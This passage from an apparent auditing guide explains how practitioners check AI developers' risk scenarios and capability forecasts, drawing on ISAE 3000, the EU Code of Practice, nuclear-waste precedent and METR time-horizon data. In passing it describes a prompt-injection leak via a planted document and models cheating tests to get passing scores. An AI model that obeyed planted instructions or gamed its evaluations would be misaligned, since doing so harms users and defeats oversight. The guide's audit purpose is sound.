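Redactions can be as damaging as missing access. After METR's report on Anthropic's pace, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check, ETV Bharat reports. He defended withholding the exact causes of the speedup because they were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. The second reason is serious, but readers need to know the causes of a trend more than anything else to judge whether it will continue. If a capability forecast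 is published with those causes redacted, the public has to take the practitioner's word for it. The practitioner should at least have seen them, and should be free to say what kind of information is missing.

### Accepting, narrowing or declining

Before signing, the practitioner can list the evidence that each part of the claim needs and compare it with the access on offer. Under ISAE 3000, practitioners must not accept a job as an assurance engagement if the client's limits would prevent them from reaching a conclusion, unless the law requires them to accept it. In the example, a ban on interviewing the people who tested the safeguards would probably matter, though a ban on seeing customer data might not.

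If the practitioner would otherwise decline the engagement, the developer can narrow its claim, shorten the period, or hire the practitioner for agreed-upon procedures instead. In agreed-upon procedures, the practitioner carries out specified checks and reports the findings without giving an overall conclusion. For instance, the practitioner might recompute the risk model and report that the arithmetic is correct. Everyone then has to avoid calling the result assurance.

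If the practitioner accepts, the engagement letter should fix the exact wording of the claim, its users, the criteria, the level of assurance, the label on each assumption, the practitioner's access, and who decides on publication and redactions. If the developer later asks to change these terms, ISAE 3000 allows the practitioner to agree only with reasonable justification, and the practitioner may not disregard evidence gathered before the change. So if early work shows that the safeguards fail more often than the developer thought, the developer can't avoid that finding by turning "the safeguards hold" into a hypothetical assumption halfway through the engagement.

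## Checking whether the scenarios cover the ways harm could happen

A scenario describes a sequence of events that leads from a starting condition to a harm. If nobody on the developer's team thinks of a sequence, the effect on the risk estimate is the same as giving it a probability of zero. Careful arithmetic won't fix this, so the practitioner should check the set of scenarios before checking any numbers attached to them.

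Nobody can prove that a set of scenarios is complete. But the practitioner can find out how the developer produced it, which scenarios the developer rejected and why, and whether outsiders starting from scratch produce a similar list.

The wording of the claim limits which scenarios are considered. In the running example, the developer's claim is about an "attack", which leaves out accidents. A safety case that argues the model is safe to release therefore needs another claim, with its own scenarios, to cover accidents.

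### How developers generate scenarios

Engineers often use fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from a harm, such as a city losing power, and works backwards through its possible causes. An event tree starts from a trigger, such as the theft of a model, and branches forward wherever events could go more than one way. A fault tree misses any harm that nobody thought to start from, and an event tree misses any trigger that nobody listed, so a developer should normally use both.

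Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, discuss how to adapt these methods to AI. They also warn that a safety case can't replace a separate scenario exercise, because people write safety cases to support a particular argument rather than to map every risk. The scenarios that argument needs may be only a small part of what could happen.

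Another method is to build scenarios by combining lists. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a cyberattack by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). The actors range from hobbyists to the most capable states, the targets are sectors of critical infrastructure, and the vectors come from a study of real incidents. This produces 560 combinations. They keep those that are common in past attacks and drop those that seem unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets. They also add some novel scenarios and check their choices with cybersecurity experts.

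A grid like this helps an auditor because it shows every discarded combination. Its weak point is that discarding combinations based on past attacks reflects what people could do without the new model. For example, amateurs rarely attack defence networks because they lack the skill, but the model may supply it. Murray and colleagues partly guard against this by including novel scenarios. The auditor should still ask whether the developer judged each combination on the assumption that the attacker has the model.

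More detail doesn't always improve coverage. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert estimating whether a state could break into a network can draw on everything they know, including routes nobody has written down. Splitting the question into steps limits the expert to particular routes and leaves out some real ones, so a detailed tree needs a branch for "any other way".

Whatever the method, the practitioner should ask for four things:

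- a dated description of how the developer generated the scenarios and who took part;
- the full list before anyone removed anything;
- the rejected scenarios, with the reason for each rejection, who made it, and what evidence would reverse it;
- a record of which scenarios the developer merged.

Merged scenarios deserve attention because merging can remove a scenario from the analysis without anyone explicitly rejecting it. If the developer merges "an employee steals the model" into "someone steals the model" and then analyses only outside hackers, theft by an employee goes unanalysed.

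### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

In probabilistic risk assessment, a technique from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, analysts trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, then estimate how likely and how severe each would be. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes a version for general-purpose AI. It is a useful source of scenarios even if one doubts the estimates it produces.

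Assessors work through a taxonomy with four parts: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and what parts of the world it could damage. For each item, they assume the highest level plausible for this system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. In deeper assessments, they also examine pairs of items, because features that look harmless alone may be dangerous together.

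Assessors then connect the system to the harm by reasoning forward from the system and backward from the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an assistant that stores outside documents. Reasoning forward, assessors would trace how an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and how the assistant later retrieves it while answering a routine question and sends confidential data to the attacker. Reasoning backward from the leak, they would ask what else could have caused it, and might find a badly set permission that could expose the data without an attacker.

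The proposal also separates harms a system causes by doing something well from those it causes by doing something badly. A practitioner can easily check whether the scenarios cover both. If all 30 scenarios in a safety case involve a competent model helping a criminal, they leave out cases where the model misunderstands an instruction, or competently carries out an unsafe plan because it overlooked the side effects.

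Murray and colleagues find that this approach yields a systematic but potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios. It also can't guarantee completeness. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may focus on the categories and examples in front of them and overlook stranger possibilities, and that the method can't fully deal with risks nobody has imagined. The method has no fixed rule for when to stop, so assessors decide when they have sampled an item enough and write down why. The practitioner should read those explanations.

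The log of results records the scenarios that the assessors completed. The practitioner should also ask for the pathways they dropped early on, when they chose which to pursue based on a rough sense of severity. The paper reports favourable comments from expert reviewers, but it doesn't study how many hazards the method catches, leaving that to future work. A developer that used the method followed a good process, but that isn't yet evidence that its scenarios cover more than another team's would.

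### What the EU Code requires

Before writing scenarios, signatories of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* list the risks their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking account of incidents and near misses. The list must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories then write "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, and the number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be "appropriate".

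This wording would fail the reliability test for criteria, because two competent practitioners could easily disagree about whether six scenarios are appropriate. The Code sets no minimum number and no explicit rule for rejecting scenarios. It requires signatories to describe, in their report to the AI Office, how they identified risks, and to keep track of key decisions in case the Office asks about them. Rejecting a scenario is arguably a key decision, so the practitioner has a good reason to ask for the list of rejected scenarios.

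Some provisions give developers an incentive to write fewer scenarios. Testers trying to draw out what a model can do must at least match the abilities of the misusers in the relevant scenarios, so leaving out skilled attackers weakens that requirement, although the developer must still use state-of-the-art techniques. A model can also be exempt from independent external evaluation if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For that, the developer must foresee no materially different scenario, and the model's benchmark scores and other characteristics must also qualify. If a developer relies on this exemption, the practitioner should find out who wrote the scenarios and whether they knew about the exemption.

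The Code's appendix is a useful checklist of 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors that could create a risk, such as the ability to evade oversight or interactions with other AI systems. The practitioner can match each scenario to these 37 entries and ask the developer to explain why any entry has no scenario. The Code presents the list as incomplete, so covering all 37 entries doesn't prove that the set of scenarios is complete.

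### The nuclear waste precedent

The most developed example of this work comes from the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), where the US Department of Energy buries waste from nuclear weapons production in salt beds deep under New Mexico. To get permission, the department had to assess what might happen to the site over 10,000 years. According to the National Academies' *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996), the department had to identify all significant processes and events that could affect the repository and evaluate how likely each was and what it would release. The chance of exceeding certain release limits had to be below 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times those limits had to be below 1 in 1,000.

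Galson, Swift and colleagues divide the scenario work into four tasks. Analysts identified and classified the relevant features (such as a pocket of pressurised brine), events (such as drilling a borehole) and processes (such as corrosion). They then screened these by defined criteria, combined those that remained into scenarios, and specified each scenario in enough detail to model it. The team started from a longer catalogue that the Swedish nuclear regulator had compiled, and ended up with roughly 240 entries. An AI developer can likewise start from public catalogues of AI risks and incidents instead of its own staff's ideas.

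The team coded each entry it screened out with one of three reasons, which *ISO-2 Project WIPP Independent Oversight* (2015) lists as consequence, probability and regulatory. The same three reasons would work for AI.

| Reason for rejection | Example at WIPP | Possible AI example | What the practitioner checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | A large meteorite hits the site | An attacker guesses a long, random encryption key | Whether evidence supports the figure |
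| **Consequence** | Wind erodes the surface | The model leaks a short extract from a public textbook | Whether the effect stays small when combined with other events |
| **Regulatory** | Somebody deliberately drills into the waste | Harm from a model that another company built | Who excluded it, and whether the reader knows |

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let the department leave out anything with less than 1 chance in 10,000 of happening over 10,000 years, which averages 1 in 100 million a year. The rule for Yucca Mountain, a separate proposed repository in Nevada, sets its limit at that yearly figure (as reproduced by J. J. Keller, 2025).

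An AI developer shouldn't just copy this number. Geologists can use craters and astronomy to estimate how often large meteorites strike, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks. The combined probability of the scenarios a cut-off removes also has to be small compared with the limit in the claim. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the developer drops every scenario below 1 in 1 million. Sixty dropped scenarios, each just under the cut-off, could together add almost 60 in 1 million, or 60% of the limit.

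A developer can also get a scenario under the cut-off by splitting it into variants. A scenario with a probability of 1 in 200,000 is above the cut-off of 1 in 1 million, but if the developer splits it into ten equally likely variants, each has a probability of 1 in 2 million and all ten are discarded. The practitioner should therefore apply the cut-off to families of related scenarios and ask the developer for an upper bound on the total probability of the scenarios it discarded.

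WIPP's treatment of people is more awkward, because nobody can predict what people will be doing in New Mexico thousands of years from now. The EPA didn't ask the department to try. Its rules treated accidental drilling by people looking for resources as the most severe kind of human intrusion. The department had to base the drilling rate on the previous 100 years in the surrounding region and assume that drilling methods wouldn't change. In its original application, the rate was about 47 deep boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. The buried waste covers roughly a tenth of a square kilometre, so the analysts expected about five holes through it, which made human intrusion a central part of the assessment.

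Fixing the assumption this way stopped an open-ended argument about future societies. But the regulator chose it publicly, before the department submitted its application. An AI developer that picked its own standard attacker would be choosing the test that its own safety case had to pass. The last century of drilling may be a tolerable guide to future drilling, but attackers change their methods when they get better tools or meet new defences. WIPP's rules also left out deliberate intrusion, while the developer's claim is entirely about deliberate acts. The precedent is therefore useful for cataloguing and screening, but much less useful for predicting what people will do.

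The period the scenarios cover also matters. The 10,000-year assessment covered the site after closure, and separate analyses covered its operation. In February 2014, while the site was still operating, a drum of waste burst underground and released radioactive material. A safety case whose scenarios begin on the day a model is released similarly leaves out training, testing and use inside the company, so the practitioner should check that another document covers them.

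### A test for missing branches

Experts asked to read the scenarios and say whether anything is missing may not notice the gaps. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) found in *Fault Trees* that people are bad at noticing omissions.

They gave participants a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full version had six main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, plus a branch for "all other problems". Participants estimated the share of starting failures in each branch, and on average they put 7.8% in "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. People who saw the full tree had given those three branches 39% in total, so the share for "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%. It rose to only 14.0%. Participants had moved about a sixth of the missing probability to "all other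 problems" and spread the rest over the other branches they could see. Experienced car mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches.

Car trouble is familiar, and the mechanics dealt with it for a living. Reviewers are unlikely to do better with AI attacks that haven't happened yet, although the experiment doesn't show how much worse they would do.

With the developer's agreement, the practitioner can turn the experiment into a test by removing a few important branches from a copy of the scenario tree and giving it to reviewers who haven't seen the original. The practitioner asks them what is missing and how much probability belongs in the remainder, then compares their answers with those of reviewers who have the full tree. If both groups assign about the same probability to the remainder, a reviewer's statement that the real tree "looks complete" is very weak evidence that it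 is. The practitioner should also have outside experts list the ways harm could happen before they see the developer's list.

The same research found that people give a branch more weight when they see it split into two. So a tree with eight branches for hacking and one for accidents may make hacking look more important simply because its authors knew more about hacking.

### A test for persuasive detail

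A scenario can also seem more likely than it is because it makes a good story. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland in the same year.

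An invasion and a suspension together can't be more probable than a suspension alone, because every future that contains both contains a suspension. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension and 0.14% for the suspension alone. Adding a cause made the outcome seem more than three times as likely. No analyst contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version, but someone reading a safety case normally sees only one version too.

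A practitioner can test for this by deleting a cause or a step from one of the developer's detailed scenarios. For example, "Criminals steal the model, retrain it and use it to shut down a hospital network" becomes "someone uses the model to shut down a hospital network." Separate groups of experts then estimate the probability of each version. The estimate for the shorter version should be at least as high. If it is clearly lower, the story's details are influencing the experts' estimates, and the practitioner has reason to doubt their other estimates too.

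The practitioner can also use the shorter version to check coverage, by asking what share of all hospital shutdowns caused with the model would follow the detailed story. If the developer answers one in ten, other scenarios in the set need to cover the remaining nine-tenths. A safety case built on a few vivid stories can easily assign too much probability to those stories and too little to everything else.

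### Estimating how many scenarios are missing

Software engineers face a similar problem when they want to know how many faults a code inspection has missed. One solution, borrowed from ecologists who count wild animals, is to have two teams search independently and see how much their findings overlap.

Suppose one team lists 30 scenarios and another lists 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it is equally good at finding scenarios in general, its 24 are 60% of the total, which gives

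30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

Together, the teams found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different scenarios out of an estimated total of about 40, so about four are missing. With numbers this small, the estimate could be off by chance alone, and the true total could be as high as about 45.

The calculation works only if finding a scenario is no easier for the second team when the first has also found it. In practice, some scenarios are famous and others are obscure. Imagine there are really 80 scenarios, of which 20 are famous and 60 obscure. Each team finds 90% of the famous ones. The first team finds 20% of the obscure ones and the second finds 10%. The first team then lists 18 + 12 = 30, and the second lists 18 + 6 = 24, just as before. The expected overlap is

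20 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 17.4,

and the formula gives about 41 scenarios in all. The true number is nearly twice that. Most of the overlap comes from the scenarios everyone knows, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are. It gets worse if the teams have read the same papers or used the same AI model to brainstorm, since a scenario that neither team could think of has no effect on the estimate at all.

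The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on misuse and the other on accidents, their lists will overlap little even if they have found nearly everything between them. Both teams should therefore receive the same broad instructions, but have different backgrounds and no contact.

Somebody also has to decide which scenarios match, and this judgement can change the result substantially. If a loose rule produces 22 matches, the formula estimates about 33 scenarios in total, of which 32 have been found, so the set looks almost complete. If a strict rule produces 12 matches, the estimate is 60, of which 42 have been found. The practitioner should set the rule before seeing the lists and have someone from outside the developer apply it.

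Even a good estimate of the number of missing scenarios doesn't measure how severe they are, because the formula counts a minor data leak and a mass-casualty attack equally. Four missing scenarios might barely add to the risk, or one of them alone might carry more risk than the claim allows. The method is therefore better for exposing a poor set of scenarios than for approving a good one. A large estimated gap is a strong reason to have the developer revise the set, but a small gap may only mean that both teams think alike.

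### Signs of a weak set

Some weaknesses are visible on a first reading:

- Every scenario ends at an existing safeguard. If 20 attacks all finish with the monitoring system catching the attacker, the authors probably started from their safeguards and wrote attacks to fit. The practitioner should ask what would happen next if each safeguard failed, and for at least one scenario that no current safeguard would stop.
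- There is no remainder category. Without one, the developer is claiming that every possible route to the harm is on its list. A remainder with a token probability is hardly better, and the developer should explain how it chose the figure.
- Rejections cite implausibility without a reason. "Unrealistic" only repeats the decision. "This attack needs equipment that only a few government laboratories own" gives a fact that the practitioner can check, and shows what would reopen the question, such as a commercial supplier starting to sell it.

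The developer can often repair these faults within days by extending the scenarios, adding a remainder and writing out the reasons. If it refuses, or turns out to have no reasons, the practitioner should treat the total risk figure as covering only the listed scenarios.

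## Checking a forecast of when a capability will arrive

Measure 1.1 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires each signatory to estimate when it "reasonably foresees" having a model that passes the highest risk tier reached so far. The signatory must do this for each risk for which it has defined tiers. The estimate may be a time range or a probability distribution, and the signatory must justify it, including the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

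The practitioner can ask to see all of this, but the measure doesn't define "reasonably foresees". One company could report the date by which it thinks a crossing is more likely than not, and another could report the date by which it thinks there is a 10% chance of one. Two companies with identical beliefs could report dates a year apart, and both would comply. So the practitioner first has to find out what probability the company assigns to a crossing by the date it reports.

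Signatories must also review their frameworks at least every 12 months after a release, and sooner if a model's capabilities are likely to change materially. In each review, they must consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months. The Code mentions extrapolation and trend forecasting as inputs to risk assessment, but it doesn't set a method for making or testing these forecasts.

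### Combining companies' estimates

Under Measure 1.1, signatories may take into account forecasts that they produce together with other providers. On 27 March 2026, the taskforce in which signatories meet the AI Office discussed combining companies' estimates. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* lists "marginal-risk" clauses among the safety topics for the meeting on 17 July. Under these clauses, a company may consider advancing its models' capabilities because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe systems. The AI Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances. If a joint forecast predicts that a rival is about to cross a threshold, a company could use it to justify crossing the threshold too, so the practitioner should ask what the forecast is for.

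A simple average of companies' estimates can understate the chance that at least one of them will cross a threshold. Suppose three companies each estimate a 20% chance that they will cross it by the end of 2027. The average is 20%, but if their progress is independent, the chance that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. It is 20% only if they all cross together or not at all. A regulator who worries about the first dangerous model has to judge where between 20% and 49% this chance lies. The estimates also need to use a common threshold, because the Code lets each company define its own tiers.

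Agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence when they draw on the same public data than when they reach their estimates independently. For example, Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano both issued new predictions in response to a single METR report in November 2026.

### Extending a trend

Suppose a developer defines its next tier as a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled human takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures this. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. It then runs the model six times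 on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model works, since the model usually finishes much faster than the human.

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

delay = doubling time × log₂(target / present).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Getting from 12 to 160 hours takes log₂(160/12) ≈ 3.74 doublings. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time, and its estimates give three very different delays.

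| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Delay from February 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 331 days | Around New Year 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 489 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 734 days | Early 2028 |

The fits behind these doubling times differ only in the years they cover, yet the arrival dates are 13 months apart. A long window reduces the effect of chance but includes models built by methods nobody uses any more, while a short one has fewer data points. The practitioner should ask the developer when it chose its window, and whether it had already seen the date each window gives. The three dates aren't a probability distribution, since they reflect only one source of uncertainty.

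The table also mixes two versions of the data. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting on 3 March 2026. The 12-hour figure follows that correction, but the doubling times precede it. If the 12-hour figure were 20% too high, and the true horizon were 10 hours, the delay would grow by 23 to 52 days. That is small compared with the effect of the window, but the developer should still redo the calculation with one version of the data.

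Changing the tasks has a larger effect. When METR moved to a bigger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The measured horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. With the old doubling time, the middle row of the table would be 617 days, about four months longer than with the new one.

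Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted to models whose horizons were passing through the easier range could overestimate how fast horizons will grow beyond it. The developer can check this by refitting the trend using only models whose horizons exceed 30 minutes, though few data points will remain.

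The growth rate may also change. METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. That comparison can't rule out a later change, and there is evidence of one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), mentioned earlier, found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the increase is measured against March 2024 to October 2025, and METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the increase look larger.

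That study measured progress on a capabilities index instead of time horizons, but its range can still serve as a stress test. Dividing the 331 days in the first row by 1.3 and by 3 gives 255 and 110 days, which would put the 160-hour model between about June and October 2026. The developer should have considered these early dates, even though it may have good reasons to reject them.

### Whether anyone can measure the threshold

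METR's task set couldn't have shown whether a model reached 160 hours by October, the threshold the developer chose in the example. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours, a tenth of that threshold, are unreliable with those tasks, because a model that strong succeeds at nearly all of them.

The rule for counting cheating can matter even more. Models sometimes get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Counting such a run as a failure lowers the horizon, and counting it as a success raises it. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. At 11.3 hours, the model was 3.8 doublings short of 160 hours, or about 11 months at the fastest rate in the table, but at over 270 hours it had already passed that mark. A developer that doesn't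 fix the rule in advance can choose between these results later.

METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents the update. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some are more open-ended. Some capabilities still improve exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A developer that relies on the older trend should now repeat its forecast with the new measurements and explain any difference.

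Forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks can also be checked against how models perform on real work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared extrapolated time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's reports on their own research tasks. He estimates that the length of task models complete with 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

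If a 33-fold gap also applied at 50% success, closing it would take another five doublings. That would add 447 to 991 days to the delays in the table, more than the original delay in every row. The choice of task can therefore matter more than the growth rate.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the popular forecasts imply. Growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could manage at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is at least roughly as fast as the slowest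 pace in the table. Agents may be improving quickly at tasks they sometimes complete while remaining too unreliable to work unsupervised.

The success rate that matters depends on the scenario. A company that wants to replace a researcher may need a model that succeeds 99% of the time. A much lower rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again without being caught, since ten independent attempts at 10% each give a 65% chance of at least one success. If a developer forecasts when a model will reach 50% on such an attack, the date may fall well after the danger begins.

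### Predicting from scale or from general benchmarks

A forecaster can predict a capability from a quantity that is easier to forecast, rather than by extending the capability's own trend. One way is to estimate how performance rises with the computing power and data used in training, then apply that relationship to the next training run. Another is to use a general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five more ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

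If the index rises by 15 points a year, for example, this rule implies three doublings a year, or one about every 122 days. That is close to METR's 131 days, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the rule came from the same models that METR had measured. The two methods share their data, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too.

The best test is for the developer to fit the relationship to older models, use it to predict the newest models' results, and compare the predictions with the measured results. The practitioner should choose the cut-off date, because a developer that tries several can report the one that worked. Seeing the errors separately for each developer and training method also helps, because a relationship that holds on average may fail for the kind of model the safety case is about.

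A smooth rise in a general score can also hide a sudden rise in a particular skill. If an attack has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack 12% of the time. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 98% it completes 67%. A chart of success per step would show modest progress, even though the chance of completing the attack rose more than fivefold. The developer should therefore forecast success at the dangerous task as well as the average score on its parts.

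The forecast must also include everything that is driving progress. Barnett and Thiergart list changes in architecture, data quality and training methods alongside total computing power, and think evaluators could track these if developers had to report them honestly. Even with good records, people can disagree about what caused an acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause Anthropic's, and attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The cause affects the forecast because a speed-up due to spending should fade when spending falls, whereas one due to AI could lead to further speed-ups.

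Public data may also lag behind a developer's internal results. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 on Anthropic's own index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, because it included models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. An outside forecaster would have worked from the lower figure. The practitioner should ask whether the developer's forecast uses its newest internal results and, if not, why.

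### Watching for precursor capabilities

Some developers watch for a precursor, a simpler skill that should appear before the dangerous one, instead of forecasting a date. The practitioner has to test whether the dangerous skill requires the precursor and whether the precursor appears early enough to give warning.

Suppose a developer expects that a model must be able to find flaws in small programs before it can break into a well-defended company network. A model without this precursor skill might instead get in by tricking an employee into giving up a password. To check for other routes, the practitioner can ask a red team to attempt the break-in without using that skill. If the team finds another way in, the skill isn't necessary and its absence is weak evidence of safety. People with outside tools, or a second AI model, may also supply the missing skill.

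Past models also offer some evidence. The developer can take a milder skill that many models already have and check whether each of them had the supposed precursor. If there are 12 such models and all of them had the precursor, the 95% upper bound on the share of such models without it is still about 22%. This bound assumes the models are independent, which they usually aren't, since several may come from the same company. The result also has to carry over from the milder skill to the dangerous one, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has a good method for showing that one capability must appear before another.

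Early enough means early enough to do something about it. The warning a developer can use is

time from precursor to danger − time between tests − time to run the test − time to respond.

Suppose the precursor appears two doublings before the dangerous skill. The developer tests every 90 days, needs 14 days to evaluate a model and takes 120 days to install safeguards, so it needs 224 days in all. METR says its evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, so 14 days isn't a high estimate.

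| Doubling time | Time from precursor to danger | Time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | 177 days | 47 days too late |
| 130.8 days | 262 days | 38 days |
| 196.5 days | 393 days | 169 days |

The same testing plan leaves ample time under one trend but fails under another. Testing every 30 days instead of every 90 would make the plan work in the first row, but with only 13 days to spare.

This calculation assumes steady progress, but progress can come in jumps. If a developer tests only finished models and trains the next one with ten times the computing power, the precursor and the dangerous skill may both appear in the same model. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that a third factor could cause both at once. Testing more often during training helps with large training runs. Under the EU Code, signatories are already expected to run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they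 may define by time, computing power or stage of development. The practitioner can compare the spacing of those points with the gap the developer claims between the two skills. If the skills do arrive together, no testing schedule will help, so the developer needs safeguards in place before training starts.

Testers may also miss a precursor because they didn't try hard enough to draw it out. A report that no precursor has been seen should therefore include a record of who looked, what tools they used, and how much time and computing power they had.

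### How earlier forecasts fared

Some well-known forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts on topics such as coding benchmarks and time horizons, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is about 2, but its range starts at 1.3, so Greenblatt's upper figure might still be right.

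Other forecasts have predicted capabilities too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. A later grading of its predictions found that progress had been slower than forecast. Naam calculates that the scenario overstated by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks that AI can now do. He acknowledges that *AI 2027* based its forecast on METR's benchmark tasks and warned that real work might differ.

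METR found a doubling of research speed, which Mowshowitz puts several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The scenario can be both too fast in forecasting the length of tasks AI completes and too slow in forecasting how much AI helps researchers.

These cases are too few to show that forecasters always underestimate AI or always exaggerate it, and people remember them because the misses were striking. The practitioner shouldn't move a developer's date six months earlier or later because of them. Before counting a scenario as a miss, the practitioner should also check that its authors meant it as a best estimate.

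### Testing a forecaster's record

A better approach is to collect every forecast the developer's team has made and check how often the predicted events happened. The collection has to include forecasts the team withdrew, revised or made only for internal use. A list the team makes from memory will tend to overrepresent its successes.

Suppose the team gave a 10% chance to each of 20 events, such as "a model will pass this test by June," and five of them occurred. A well-calibrated team would expect two. If the events are independent, the number that occur follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of five or more is

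1 − Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(20−*k*), summed from *k* = 0 to 4,

which is about 4%. So either the team was unlucky or its probabilities were too low. The practitioner should ask for an explanation before relying on its next 10%.

Independence makes a large difference. Suppose the 20 forecasts cover four models, with five similar tests for each, and a model passes either all five of its tests or none. One strong model would then produce five events. The chance of at least one such model is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so the same record would not be surprising. AI forecasts often have this structure, because one new model can beat a dozen benchmarks in a week. The practitioner should group forecasts that could come true for the same reason and count the groups.

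A bad forecaster can also pass this test when the record is this short, so passing is only weak reassurance. If the true chance of each event were 20%, twice what the team said, fewer than five would still occur about 63% of the time. If none of the 20 events occurred, that would be little evidence that the team was too pessimistic, since even a well-calibrated team would see this 12% of the time.

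The practitioner should also check which kinds of events the team has forecast before. A team can have an excellent record of predicting benchmark scores three months ahead but none of predicting dangerous skills a year ahead. Most developers are probably in this position.

### What to require

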